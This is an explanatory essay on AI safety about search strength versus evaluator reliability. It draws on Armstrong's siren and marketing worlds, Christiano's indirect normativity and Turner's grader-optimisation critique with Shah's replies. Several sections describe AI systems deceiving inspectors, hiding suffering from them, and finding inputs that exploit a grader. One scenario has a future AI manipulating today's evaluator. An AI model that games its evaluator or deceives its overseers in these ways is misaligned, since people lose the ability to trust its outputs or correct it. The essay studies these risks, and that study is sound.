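# Whether a search must be weaker than the process that evaluates its results

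## Search, evaluation and the dispute of 2014

In artificial intelligence, a search is any process that produces candidates and returns the ones that score well. The candidates may be moves in a game, proofs, bridge designs, answers to a question or plans for a whole society. The evaluator is whatever scores them. It may be a formula, a suite of software tests, a trained model, a person, or a group of people with tools. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay on what training produces inside AI systems, similarly uses "search" for a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. The term covers both a program that draws ten answers at random and keeps the highest-scoring one, and an AI that plans for a month and weighs millions of alternatives.

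One dispute in AI safety concerns how strong a search may be compared with the process that evaluates its results. The dispute goes back to a LessWrong post, *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Armstrong, 2014), which argued that a powerful search will find candidates that look good to an imperfect evaluator but are bad. A commenter asked why anybody would make the search stronger than the evaluator. The exchange that followed is only a few sentences long, but the question is hard to settle, partly because "stronger" has several meanings.

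### A pile of applications

A firm that wants to hire one engineer might have a recruiter read each application and give it a mark, then hire the person with the highest mark. The applications and the rule of choosing the highest mark make up the search, and the recruiter is the evaluator. Her mark is the score. The true value is how well the person would do the job, which she never sees while reading. More generally, a candidate's true value is how good it is by the standard that the evaluator's makers wanted to capture.

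Marks usually agree with true values, which is why the firm uses a recruiter. Suppose that one applicant in 2,000 has invented a career so skilfully that this recruiter would mark the application above every honest one. Such an application is an exploitable error, meaning a candidate that the search can reach and that the evaluator scores far above its true value. If ten people apply, the chance that the pile contains such a forgery is about half a per cent. If ten thousand apply, the chance is over 99 per cent, and the firm almost certainly hires a fraud. The recruiter is equally careful in both cases, but the search pressure is greater in the second. Search pressure is how strongly the process selects for a high score, and here the number of applications measures it. (Engineers call this procedure, drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score, best-of-n.) The recruiter's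 reliability therefore depends on the search. An evaluator is robust for a given search if that search can reach no exploitable error, so this recruiter is robust for most piles of ten and for hardly any pile of ten thousand.

The applicants can also adapt. Once they learn which phrases earn marks, they use them, and the firm learns less from the marks than it did before. This is Goodhart's law, which Armstrong quotes in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The problem can arise without adaptation, since none of the ten thousand applicants had studied the recruiter, but adaptation makes forgeries more common.

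A commenter under the post suggested that machine learning already had a plainer word for the problem, overfitting, which means that a model fits the random noise in its data instead of the pattern. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that the two ideas are close but that here the target is wrong. The search fits what the inspectors approve of, when it should fit what is good. More data usually helps an overfitted model, but more marks from the same recruiter would only reproduce her blind spot.

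AI developers run something like this hiring process all the time. They train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score another system's outputs, and then they select or train for outputs with high scores. This relies on a difference between generation, producing a candidate that meets a requirement, and verification, checking whether a given candidate meets it. Verification is often easier. For example, it is easier to check a sudoku solution than to find one. Some outputs are too long or too difficult for people to judge unaided, so researchers are developing scalable oversight, a family of methods in which AI helps the human judges.

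### Two claims about strong searches

Armstrong makes two claims. The first, that a strong search is dangerous only if the evaluator is imperfect, is close to true by definition. If every score equals the true value, the candidate with the highest score is the best one, and a harder search can only find something better. The evaluator need not even be perfect, because an error does no harm if the search never reaches it. For example, a recruiter who would fall for a certain forgery loses nothing if nobody has written it. The claim leaves out any damage the search might do while running, for instance if the search is an AI that interferes with its surroundings. Armstrong excludes such damage by stipulating that the AI in his thought experiment carries out every step honestly and can do harm only through its choice of what to present.

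The second claim is that a strong search therefore needs an evaluator so good that building it nearly solves value alignment. Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people value, which includes stating or learning what that is. The candidates in Armstrong's post are whole future worlds, among them "siren worlds" that conceal something terrible behind an attractive surface. People inspect these worlds using what he calls inspection criteria, which include their values, the way they follow up first impressions, and every check they devise to find out what is really going on. These criteria are still far simpler than a universe, so a superintelligent designer could satisfy all of them and do as it liked with the rest of the world. The exception would be perfect criteria that already contained a good solution to the problem of value, but in that case, as Armstrong remarks,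 the problem of building a friendly AI is solved anyway. Further layers of checking don't change this in principle, because the search then selects for worlds that pass those layers as well.

How much of the second claim follows from the first depends on the candidates being evaluated. If they are factorisations of a large number, multiplication is a perfect evaluator and requires no knowledge of human values. If they are entire futures, an evaluator without exploitable errors would need a standard for what makes a future good, in roughly the detail that an AI would need to pursue it. Business plans, software and research papers lie in between. Armstrong's argument is most convincing for futures and would need extra premises to apply to software.

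### Christiano's definition of "good"

Armstrong says a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, inspired the post. The proposal belongs to an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. The EA Forum topic page *Indirect normativity* describes this approach as trying to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The designer writes down a process for working out what is good, and gives the AI the goal of doing whatever would be best according to that process.

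In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a process precise. As far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats or restrictions. He didn't regard it as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The construction starts from high-resolution data about a real person. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, then defines a virtual human mathematically as the simplest system that would match those data. The definition places this virtual human in an imaginary environment with a large amount of computing power and the ability to copy himself, so that he can think for as long as the question requires. His final report determines what the AI values. In the simplest version, the process produces a single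 number rather than a description of a goal, and the AI tries to influence that number.

The definition amounts to code that would produce an answer if it ran for a very long time. Nobody has to run it, because the AI only has to reason about what the answer would probably be, much as a lawyer can predict a ruling without holding the trial. Christiano hoped that, since people can see roughly where such a process leads, an AI as clever as they are could see it too. One reader at the time asked whether the person at the centre must be above some threshold of intelligence, since the scheme would fail with a village fool. Another pointed out that the AI might need to run the process anyway, which might consume enormous resources. Christiano later listed two concerns about the 2012 version: an AI capable of acquiring power might be unable to reason about so abstract a definition, and hypothetical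 humans in conditions very unlike real life might reach bad conclusions.

The definition uses search to find the virtual human. Ideally, the search would find the simplest system that matches the data by testing every possible description, from the shortest upwards, until one fits. This would be brute force on an absurd scale, but the evaluator is about as simple as an evaluator can be. It compares an output with the data and counts the length of a description. It could still go wrong, because a short description might reproduce the data without describing the person, and this would be an exploitable error in the full sense. However, the error would concern the facts about a brain, and there would be no inspector for a result to manipulate.

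### The exchange

A commenter on Armstrong's post found it unclear "why you would have the searching process be more powerful than the evaluating process" if the search is only one part of a hypothetical process that defines "good". He added that in "my original proposal", which he believed had motivated the post, the only brute-force searches were for formal descriptions of physics and human brains. He called this a kind of idealised induction, or inference from data to the best description with no limit on computation. The proposal contained no search for good worlds. Since the post credits Christiano's proposal as its inspiration, the commenter is almost certainly Christiano.

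The reply must be Armstrong's, because its writer refers to the post as his own. He argued that the search would be more powerful because it requires only a powerful AI, whereas the evaluation requires an excellent evaluation process, "essentially a value alignment problem solved". He seems to have been thinking of two things that people would have to build, and to have expected a powerful AI well before an excellent evaluator. He added that the proposal had only partly motivated the post, and that the issue was a more general one about optimisation and search.

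The one-sentence rejoinder reuses the wording of the objection, so it is presumably Christiano's as well. When a hypothetical process defines "good", neither the search nor the evaluation presupposes an AI. If both are only hypothetical, it doesn't matter which one humanity learns to build first.

Armstrong and Christiano also disagree about what the 2012 proposal contains. In another comment in the thread, Armstrong apparently asserted that Christiano's original write-up "has this problem", which Christiano denies in his remark about brute-force searches. Both can be partly right. The definition includes no search for good worlds, but the virtual human has enormous computing power and is free to start one. He might generate trillions of futures and pick the one that impresses him most, and everything Armstrong feared would then happen inside the definition. Christiano's question is a fair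 answer to that, since a sensible person in this position would not run a more powerful search than he could reliably evaluate. But he would have to know how far to trust his own judgement, and people are not especially good at that.

The same comment gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on Christiano's proposal. People may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result, and approve or disapprove. The rejoinder doesn't apply to this case, because the evaluator would be a real person with limited time and the AI would be a real machine.

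### Three senses of "weaker"

The dispute stems partly from both sides measuring power on a single scale when they need at least three. A search can be weak because it uses less computation on each candidate than the evaluator does. It can also be weak because it examines too few candidates to be likely to encounter an exploitable error, or because it has less information than the evaluator about what makes a candidate good.

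A search can be weak in one of these respects and strong in another. Suppose the hiring firm replaces its job advertisement with a script that copies ten thousand CVs from a website, and the recruiter spends an hour on each. The script spends a fraction of a second per CV and has no information about engineering, so it is far weaker than the recruiter in computation per candidate and in knowledge. But it is strong in the number of candidates. At a rate of one forgery in 2,000, it gives her about five forgeries, any one of which beats every honest application. By contrast, a headhunter who coaches one applicant for three months supplies a single candidate, but she spends far more effort on it than the recruiter does, and she may know more too. Much then depends on whether she knows about the job, which helps her produce a good engineer, or about the recruiter's habits, which helps her produce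 a good application.

On this reading, Armstrong's "powerful AI" supplies computation and numbers, and his "excellent evaluation" consists of knowledge. Christiano's rejoinder succeeds for computation and numbers. Since nobody has to run the definition, it can give the evaluator a billion years per candidate and limit the search to a hundred candidates. It can't supply knowledge in the same way, because a program can't follow the instruction "Let the evaluator know what is good", and if it could, the rest of the definition would be unnecessary. Christiano instead puts a person in the evaluator's place and trusts that the person will turn time and computing power into knowledge. That may well be a reasonable bet for a thoughtful person with a billion years, but the worries about village fools and strange hypothetical conditions call it into question.

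The developer of a real system cannot simply stipulate what the search and the evaluator have available. The developer has to pay for the computation that both use, which is awkward but manageable because computation can be bought. A developer can also examine fewer candidates, but will then find fewer good ones. Knowledge of what makes a candidate good is the hardest to buy reliably, and Armstrong's answer still largely holds there.

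## Thought experiments about choosing among possible worlds

An evaluator's knowledge is least adequate when the candidates are entire futures, because no one can inspect more than a tiny part of one. Armstrong's thought experiment in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* uses this case. He imagines a superintelligent AI that is actively evil and has hidden the fact. Its makers use it as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. They ask it to design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect the designs, and if they approve of one, the plan goes ahead and works perfectly.

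### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Since the AI can do harm only through its choice of designs, its best option is a siren world, which looks wonderful on inspection and is hideous underneath. A crude one would hack the inspector's brain, perhaps with a series of coloured flashes in the scenery. Armstrong thinks that he and many of his readers would fall for something subtler. The world at first looks complicated, wrong and rather frightening, but hints at something that makes the inspector want to dig deeper. As she digs, she finds patterns from which she seems to learn what she herself values, including things she could never put into words. Whenever she has a doubt, she investigates and comes away reassured, because the AI expected her diligence and designed the world to reward it. The suffering goes on at a level of complexity that she will never reach.

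The evil AI makes siren worlds easier to imagine, but the argument doesn't need it. Any siren world an AI could design is a possible world whether or not anyone designs it, so a search through all possible worlds would eventually find it. An inspector who examined it would be deceived just as she would have been if the AI had designed it.

Armstrong suggests that genuinely good worlds, which he calls eutopias, should be far more common than siren worlds among those that pass inspection, because a siren world needs both its horrors and the machinery that hides them. This would be reassuring if the search returned one of the passing worlds at random. But a search that returns the highest-scoring world will favour whatever most impresses the inspector, and a eutopia is not designed to impress her. Armstrong calls a world at the top of that ranking a "marketing world". Its badness is a by-product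 of the effort that goes into appearances, rather than its purpose, as in a siren world.

For example, happy people don't spend the day announcing that they are happy in case an observer is looking in. An observer might well rate a world where everybody does this as happier, but something must be making them do it. In the comments, Armstrong turns this into a contest between two superintelligences. One has independently happy people whom it does not compel. The other has human-like puppets and can make them do anything or appear to feel anything, so skilfully that no observer notices. Both know the scale on which an observer will rank their worlds, and Armstrong asks which will score higher.

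The puppeteer can't lose this contest, because it can copy any display the free people put on and can also stage displays they never would. This is a good argument that scruples lower the score, but it doesn't show that the winning world is terrible, because the most impressive display available might be the one the free people were giving anyway.

### What the inspector checks

The score in this thought experiment comes from Armstrong's inspection criteria. A natural reply is to add another check, so he rules this out by defining the criteria broadly enough to cover any trick the inspector might think of.

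Suppose the inspectors begin with a summary figure, such as the average happiness that inhabitants report. The search returns the world with the highest average. The inspectors then add an automated audit that compares the reports with the inhabitants' brain activity, and the search returns a world in which both look right. Finally, they send a person to look around for a week, and the search returns a world that scores well on the summary figure, passes the audit and makes a good impression on the visitor.

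One commenter proposed that the AI hand over each design in an open format, so that the inspectors or other AIs could check it for a puppeteer. On Armstrong's account, this adds another inspection criterion, and the search would then favour designs whose puppeteer readers would miss. This seems right for a search through every possible world. It is less convincing for a limited search, because each check also removes all the bad worlds that fail it. Hiding a puppeteer from someone who has the complete design is presumably much harder than hiding it from a visitor. With enough such checks, being good might become the easiest way to look good, at least among the worlds the search has time to consider. Armstrong's argument shows that imperfect checks cannot guarantee a good world, but how much protection they give depends on how far the search goes.

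### Sampling worlds at random

Suppose, using figures from the thread under the post, that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ (a one followed by a hundred zeros) is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. Armstrong, who evidently wrote the replies defending the post, suggested searching at random through 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds. A sample of 10¹⁰¹ should contain about ten acceptable worlds, with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. The expected number of sirens is 10⁻¹⁹, so the inspector can take the highest scorer with hardly any risk of picking a siren. The larger sample should contain about a hundred acceptable worlds, and the risk is still only about one in 10¹⁸.

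A commenter doubted that a smaller sample could make a siren less likely relative to an acceptable world, since sirens make up the same proportion of small and large samples on average. Armstrong answered that it depends on the rule for choosing. If the inspector takes the top scorer, a single siren beats any number of acceptable worlds. The table below shows the results of both rules with his figures, counting marketing worlds as sirens.

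| Worlds in the sample | Acceptable worlds expected | Chance that the top scorer is a siren | Chance that a random pick from the passing worlds is a siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 63% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10¹²² | 10²² | practically 100% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The commenter is right about an inspector who picks at random among the worlds that pass. Her risk of choosing a siren stays at one in 10²⁰ however many worlds she draws, because sirens make up that fraction of the passing worlds. But he is wrong if she takes the top scorer, because her risk then grows with the sample and passes one half somewhere around 10¹²⁰ worlds. He replied that this had made the argument much clearer to him, though he still doubted whether a top-scoring world must be bad.

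Another commenter argued that a siren with a population of convincing puppets might take longer to describe than a genuinely friendly superintelligence, and would therefore be rarer. Armstrong agreed that sirens are rare. They are still dangerous because they score so high, and the earlier calculation already includes twenty orders of magnitude of rarity.

The calculation works only for random draws, as one reply in the thread noted. A search that keeps its most promising candidates and improves on them doesn't depend on a one-in-10¹²⁰ chance, because it is designed to move towards high scores. The number of candidates it has compared is therefore a poor guide to how close it has come to a siren.

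### Whether the best-looking world must be a bad one

The commenter's remaining doubt is probably the best objection in the thread. If A is how good a world really is and B is the score people designed to approximate A, the world with the highest B is unlikely to have the highest A, but we can't infer from this how far it falls short. If A and B were unrelated among the worlds that pass inspection, choosing the one with the highest B would on average be as good as choosing a passing world at random. Since people built B to track A, the highest B should do a little better than that. On this view, the marketing world falls short of the ideal but is still the best bet available.

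Armstrong replied with an example in which A is apples and B is bananas. The world with the most bananas probably has no apples at all. Suppose that a world has 100 fields, that each field grows one fruit or the other, and that a world passes inspection if at least 60 fields grow bananas. Passing worlds then have up to 40 fields of apples, and if every number from 0 to 40 is equally common, they have 20 on average. The world with the most bananas has none. Maximising bananas is therefore worse for apples than picking a passing world at random, because the two fruits compete for the same land. If both needed the same irrigation and there were land to spare, maximising bananas might well produce more apples too.

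Another commenter gave a reason to expect real improvement and deception to compete among the highest-scoring worlds. The closer a world comes to perfection, the harder it is to find a real improvement, while the difficulty of exploiting a human bias stays roughly constant. At some point deception becomes the easier way to raise the score, and the search would shift from improving the world to making it look better. The same commenter added that the resulting world could still be very good. This competition makes the top scorer worse than the ideal and, if it goes far enough, worse than an ordinary world that passes the evaluation.

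The longest dispute in the thread was about whether good things tend to occur together. One participant argued that if he asked only for a low rate of abortion, he would almost certainly also get fewer unwanted pregnancies and less poverty and sexism, because these go together. Armstrong replied that he would get a world with no conception, or possibly with no humans. The participant then narrowed the request to a low share of conceptions ending in abortion, in liberal societies where abortion and birth control are freely available. He compared this to an engineer who optimises a car for speed and efficiency but forgets to mention aerodynamics. The engineer still won't get a brick-shaped car, because it would be slow.

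The car example suits the objector because a track test measures speed itself, so air resistance affects the result whether or not anyone listed it. But an inspector of worlds often sees only signs of what she cares about. If the engineer judged cars by their brochures, a useless design might score well. Armstrong answered similarly that the AI in a marketing world optimises for being chosen, and will remove real liberty wherever doing so improves the appearance of liberty. His opponent thought that total control over people was incompatible with liberty, and that anyone describing an ideal world would surely specify liberty. Armstrong then challenged him to define it in code. They went on to argue about whether a powerful AI would have to understand the word first, and Armstrong insisted that understanding it would be useless unless the AI also had a motive to respect liberty.

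So the package argument is somewhat persuasive when the inspector can measure the thing itself, as with the track test, but much less so when an easily made imitation would satisfy her. Neither side showed how much of what people value falls into each case.

### Settling for an acceptable world

Armstrong's first remedy is satisficing, which means accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best. The inspector would count a world as acceptable if she would call it pretty cool, or even really great, and then choose at random among the acceptable ones. Sirens and marketing worlds would still pass, but ordinary good worlds would vastly outnumber them. A commenter pointed out that the higher the inspector sets her standard, the more likely she is to end up with something horrific, because in the limit only the marketing worlds pass.

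A participant called Lumifer suggested taking the first acceptable world found. Armstrong agreed that this works better than his own idea of taking the best of a limited sample, and the table shows a likely reason. To use a limited sample safely, the inspector has to choose a size that is likely to include an acceptable world but unlikely to include a siren, so she needs at least a rough idea of how common each is. If she stops at the first acceptable world, she needs neither number, and her risk stays at one in 10²⁰ however long she has to wait.

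Both methods leave open how anybody would search through possible universes. As another commenter observed, nobody has the computing power to simulate even an Earth-sized volume of one. Armstrong's other proposal is more practical. It starts with 25 yes-or-no decisions that matter for humanity's future, such as which of 25 very different AIs to switch on, or which charities to support. These decisions give 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, possible worlds. The inspector can rank them all and choose the best, because such a small set is unlikely to contain a marketing world.

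At the rates in the table, though, the chance that even one of 33.5 million random worlds was acceptable would be about 3 in 10⁹³. The proposal depends on its worlds being far from random, and Armstrong says they are, because they follow from decisions that people already consider important. The commenter who raised the objection about A and B noted that worlds that are likely to happen already reflect human values to some extent, because people act to bring about what they want. The restriction therefore reduces the number of candidates and also adds knowledge about what is good that the inspector's score doesn't contain.

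Every remedy so far depends on bad candidates being rare, and the thread describes three situations where they aren't. The simplest is that a hostile AI supplies the candidates. Satisficing doesn't help then, and Armstrong thought it would probably make things worse. A related comment argued that people shouldn't let an oracle explore futures for them unless they can trust it, and that if they can, they might as well ask it to learn what is good and explain it to them. Armstrong counted this as another argument against relying on an AI that is constrained but not friendly.

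A bad world might also pass inspection without any hostility towards the inspector. Many futures may contain a powerful AI whose makers tried to give it human values and got some detail wrong. Such worlds could look much like eutopias, and might outnumber them, since botched attempts are easier than successful ones. If nine out of ten worlds that pass inspection are of this kind, picking one at random or taking the first one goes wrong nine times out of ten. Armstrong replied only that this was an interesting thought, but it is a serious problem for his remedies because, without relying on an exotic scenario, it removes the assumption that made satisficing safe.

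In the remaining, more exotic case, the candidates contain intelligent agents that can influence the evaluator even when the search itself is blind. Armstrong gave a list of 25 decisions on the condition, which he called crucial, that none of the AIs involved is itself trying to score well on inspection. A commenter imagined that one of the decisions is whether to buy stock in a small AI company, which will use the money to build, some years later, an AI that cares only about making paperclips. That AI can reason that it will exist only if today's inspector likes the future it belongs to, so it has an incentive to make that future look good to her. It may not even need her approval, because if she views a random spot on the predicted Earth, she may see a billboard with persuasive arguments and instructions for building the paperclip AI, and follow them. This scenario requires an AI that plans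 around having been predicted, and a very accurate prediction of that AI.

One critic objected to the whole class of remedies, writing that if people know their specification is missing something important, pursuing it less effectively is a terrible idea for an AI that is about to take over the world. A later reader asked Armstrong whether he still saw siren worlds as a reason not to optimise, or only as a reason to model one's own uncertainty and preferences very carefully before optimising. Armstrong largely accepted the second reading but thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful. The title of a further post in March 2015, *Assessors that are hard to seduce*, describes the other obvious aim, which is to improve the evaluator and leave the search alone.

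### Indescribable hellworlds

A better evaluator might be a person with reliable help. In *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong (2019) asked how much such help could achieve. A hellworld is a world of very low value by human standards, such as one where large numbers of simulated people are tortured. It seems possible that a hellworld could be bad in a way that nobody could describe to us. People can take in only a finite set of descriptions, and a much smaller set if their values must stay the same. A powerful AI could deliberately put the hellish part of a world outside that set. When John Maxwell, a commenter, asked why the second set should be much smaller, Armstrong invited him to imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without his values changing.

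Armstrong then supposes that people also have a trustworthy AI, which always speaks to them in ways that increase their understanding. He argues that even if the AI could not describe the hellworld, it could always summarise what is wrong with it. It could name the value that the world violates and explain which step in working out people's values led to that value. Because human values come from humans, it is hard to see how a world could violate them if nobody could ever convey the violation to humans, even indirectly.

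This would help an inspector a great deal, since she would no longer have to find the flaw herself. But it assumes a trustworthy AI, and Armstrong is very sceptical that people can get one. He thinks that if they could, they would probably have solved the problem of friendly AI already. A comment by Dagon suggests a way to assume less. A proof is a kind of summary of a formal system that picks out the facts showing a result to be true. A helper that found the equivalent facts about a world would be useful even to an inspector who didn't trust it, as long as she could check them.

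In the comments, Kaj Sotala also questioned how much the inspector needs to know. He distinguished a world whose inhabitants suffer from one like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose inhabitants are content with lives that many outsiders would find shallow. To recognise the suffering world, an inspector needs a reasonable definition of suffering and a way to detect it, which is much less than a full account of human values. Armstrong replied that detection might be impossible if a superintelligence had deliberately hidden the suffering. Sotala didn't dispute this but still thought the task easier than working out human values first. If Sotala is right, an evaluator that excludes the worst outcomes could be much simpler than one that identifies the best, which weakens the claim that a safe evaluator must come close to solving value alignment.

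Another commenter, avturchin, tried to construct an indescribable hellworld. He imagined a world almost exactly like ours in which some unbearable form of pain occurs only in animals and in people who can't speak or can't remember it afterwards. Armstrong pointed out that avturchin had just described it. That fairly answers the question in the title of *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, but an inspector walking through this world would see nothing unusual and would approve it, even though she would understand the flaw if somebody told her about it.

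### How common the bad candidates are

The case that siren worlds exist is fairly strong. An inspector sees only a limited amount of any world, so many different worlds would look the same to her, and some of those are terrible unless what she sees determines how good a world is. A thought experiment can establish that much, but it can't establish how common each kind of world is, and the conclusions above depend on that. Armstrong's own figures, which he offered as illustrations, are loose. In the post he guesses that one would have to search at least a trillion worlds to find good ones, while the example in the comments implies about 10¹⁰⁰.

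A commenter in the *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* thread compared simulating worlds to pressing a button for money when each press carries a one-in-five-million chance of death. Each new world is another press, and a siren world takes the place of death. If one world in five million were a siren, a random sample of 33.5 million worlds would contain six or seven of them on average, and the chance of avoiding them all would be about one in 800. If only one in 10¹²⁰ were a siren, a sample of the same size would almost certainly contain none.

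Somebody in the thread suggested giving the search half of the requirements, keeping the other half back, and counting how often the results satisfy the hidden half anyway. This would test the claim that good properties occur together, and it could be done with any search that has a long list of requirements, not just a search over possible worlds. The result would be only limited evidence, however, because people can hold back only requirements they have thought of, and the others may behave differently.

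## Arguments about aiming an AI at an evaluator's approval

Armstrong's remedies limit the search or improve the evaluator. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, instead proposed changing what the searching AI wants. In several designs for safe AI, one part proposes plans, another part grades them, and the designer tries to make the first part want high grades. Turner thinks this is a mistake even if the designer succeeds, because an AI that wants high grades will look for plans that the grader overrates. An AI that wants what the grades were supposed to measure has no reason to look for such plans.

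His usual example is an AI whose makers want diamonds. The grader might be a very capable person who estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the AI wants a high estimate, producing diamonds is only one way to get it, and a plan that confuses the person may work better. Such a plan exploits an error in the person's estimate, so the designer has built an AI that searches for these errors on purpose.

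Turner's objection doesn't depend on the AI tampering with anything, or even on the grader existing. The grade could be whatever Albert Einstein would give the plan after thinking about it for a while. The objection therefore also covers indirect normativity, including the simplest version of Christiano's 2012 proposal, whenever the AI's goal is a high rating from an idealised judge.

### Two children

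Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son keeps getting into trouble at school. In the example, she can choose what he will care about. Turner calls the boy "evaluation-child" if she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and "value-child" if she makes him care about actually working hard and behaving well.

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother, and he picks whichever plan it rates highest. At first he behaves just like value-child. As he gets cleverer, he realises that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. He starts to spend a little less time on schoolwork and more near the gym. Eventually he understands her evaluation procedure so well that he finds a freak input: the model rates drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with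 his head tilted at 63 degrees at ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child may learn just as much about his mother, but he has no use for the scribbles, because he cares about working hard and drawing them isn't hard work.

Value-child also judges plans, so the difference is easy to miss. In Turner's account of value-child's first day, some friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. Value-child predicts that he will daydream about it in maths, so he asks a classmate about problem three as an excuse to walk away. He compared two futures and chose one, but he was trying to pay attention in maths, not to find the plan he would rate highest. Turner doesn't object to a person thinking of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picking the one that sounds most fun. He would object if the person's only goal in life were to find the plan they would rate as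 most fun.

By definition, an agent that wants only a high score will choose an exploitable error if it finds one that outscores every honest plan, and Shah, Turner's main critic, accepts this. The argument also makes two factual claims, that a capable AI could find such an error in any grader people can build, and that training can produce something like value-child. The parable can't support the second claim, because the mother simply gets to choose what her child cares about. Turner's evidence for it is that some people care about hard work for its own sake. This shows that such minds are possible, but not that anyone knows how to train an AI to have one.

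### Simple goals and clever graders

Armstrong thought an excellent evaluator would be hard to build because it would have to contain human values. Turner disagrees about the source of the difficulty. He expects a superintelligent AI that can choose among all the plans open to it in the real world to exploit the grader even when the goal involves hardly any human values, such as planting flowers, moving a single strawberry or playing noughts and crosses. The scribbles work on the mother because of a flaw in how she evaluates hard work, even though she knows what hard work is. If Turner is right, solving value alignment wouldn't be enough to produce a safe evaluator, because a person could know exactly what is good and still be wrong about whether a particular plan leads to it.

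One reader thought this claim was too broad. A grader could give one point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and zero for every other plan, and no AI could fool it. Turner accepted the example and restricted his claim to real-world plans that people want but could not have specified themselves. The restriction to the real world matters because grading such a plan requires predicting its consequences, and there is no check as conclusive as multiplying the factors together to verify a factorisation.

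An obvious response is to strengthen the grader whenever the AI gets stronger, so that the AI can't exploit it at any stage. This seems feasible if evaluating plans is easier than generating them. Turner replies that evaluation is no longer easier once the AI knows the grading method and tries to defeat it. For example, an inspector might need a week to check a bridge design that took an honest engineer a year. But if an engineer wants to hide a weak joint and knows which checks the inspector runs, a week may be far too short.

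Turner suspected that a human-level grader couldn't withstand a human-level proposer, and he saw no reason the grader would do better as both got smarter. He was about 95 per cent confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against AIs as intelligent as the proposer, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the proposer. Both figures are subjective estimates.

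One of Turner's examples of an evaluator is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years on each plan. Turner argued that some long sequence of actions would impair all of them and make them give it a huge score. Wei Dai, a commenter, answered that he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers, and that if he still wasn't sure he could evaluate a plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner replied that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure gets hacked. This seems too strong, because Dai's evaluator only has to be safe for the plans it agrees to look at. But Dai would still need a reliable way to decide which plans to look at, and a clever proposer would try to manipulate that decision.

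Dai also pointed out that charitable funders have to judge large numbers of proposals, some of them dishonest. They try to make their assessments harder to game, and nobody says their work is bound to fail. Turner answered that funders have to deal with other people, some of whom want status or power. Someone designing an AI from scratch can choose what goes into it, he argued, and would be foolish to include the equivalent of applicants who care only about the funder's verdict.

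### The non-adversarial principle

This answer rests on the non-adversarial principle, which Turner borrows from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety. Under this principle, nobody should build a computation that is trying to hurt them and then rely on something else to stop it. If the safeguard fails, they get hurt, and even if it works, they have spent computing power on two computations that cancel each other out. In the design Turner criticises, the proposer uses its intelligence to trick the grader, and the grader uses its own to avoid being tricked.

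Charles Foster, who defended Turner's view in the comments, went further and argued that an agent built like this works against its own interests and would abandon the arrangement if it thought about it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, citing AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible course of action and maximises an external reward. AIXI would gain nothing by its own standards by stopping, because it has no separate opinion about diamonds that could make the reward look mistaken. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much.

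The conflict is therefore between the AI and the people who built it. Shah thinks some conflict of this kind is unavoidable whenever people delegate to an agent whose goals may differ from theirs. In his view, the non-adversarial principle identifies a real drawback of aiming an AI at a grader, but it is a reason to prefer another design only if that design reduces the conflict.

### Values that are slightly wrong

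Shah called Turner's argument important but rejected the conclusion that people should give up on graders. In nearly every proposal that he thinks might help, people supply information about what is good, which influences the plans the AI selects. This process can always go slightly wrong, so that the AI selects for something else, and a capable AI selects hard enough to turn a slight error into a bad outcome. Shah thinks Turner describes the danger that an AI that wants high grades may trick the grader, but leaves out the danger that an AI with instilled values may have the wrong ones.

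The parable compares a flawed grader with values that the mother has instilled successfully. Shah asks why she didn't get "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This boy enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Something similar could happen with diamonds. The trainers might reward the AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones, and the AI would learn to pursue pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks" when that thought happened to lead to diamonds. Later, with no grader left to fool, the AI would use all its intelligence to pursue the wrong goal and fill the universe with clear quartz.

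Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. Many people love their mothers, although there is no single correct way to do so. He imagined two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink stones and one who prefers white. He expected that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, whereas an AI that wants high diamond estimates would not. Even a bad value can be harmless if it rarely applies. If some value controlled all of Turner's decisions, but only when he saw one particular QR code, his life would probably turn out much the same.

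These examples are convincing, but Shah's are of a different kind. A person who prefers pink diamonds still wants diamonds, while an AI that wants pictures of diamonds doesn't want the diamonds themselves. How much tolerance there is depends on which errors training tends to produce, and neither set of examples shows which those are.

Shah argues that a grader likewise doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the particular agent it grades can't exploit its errors. The AI's abilities may grow quickly, though, allowing it to exploit more of those errors. Shah answers that a good grader would reject any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. He adds that an AI with good values isn't obviously safe as it becomes smarter either. He thinks that if people could edit their own brains, several would carelessly destroy themselves.

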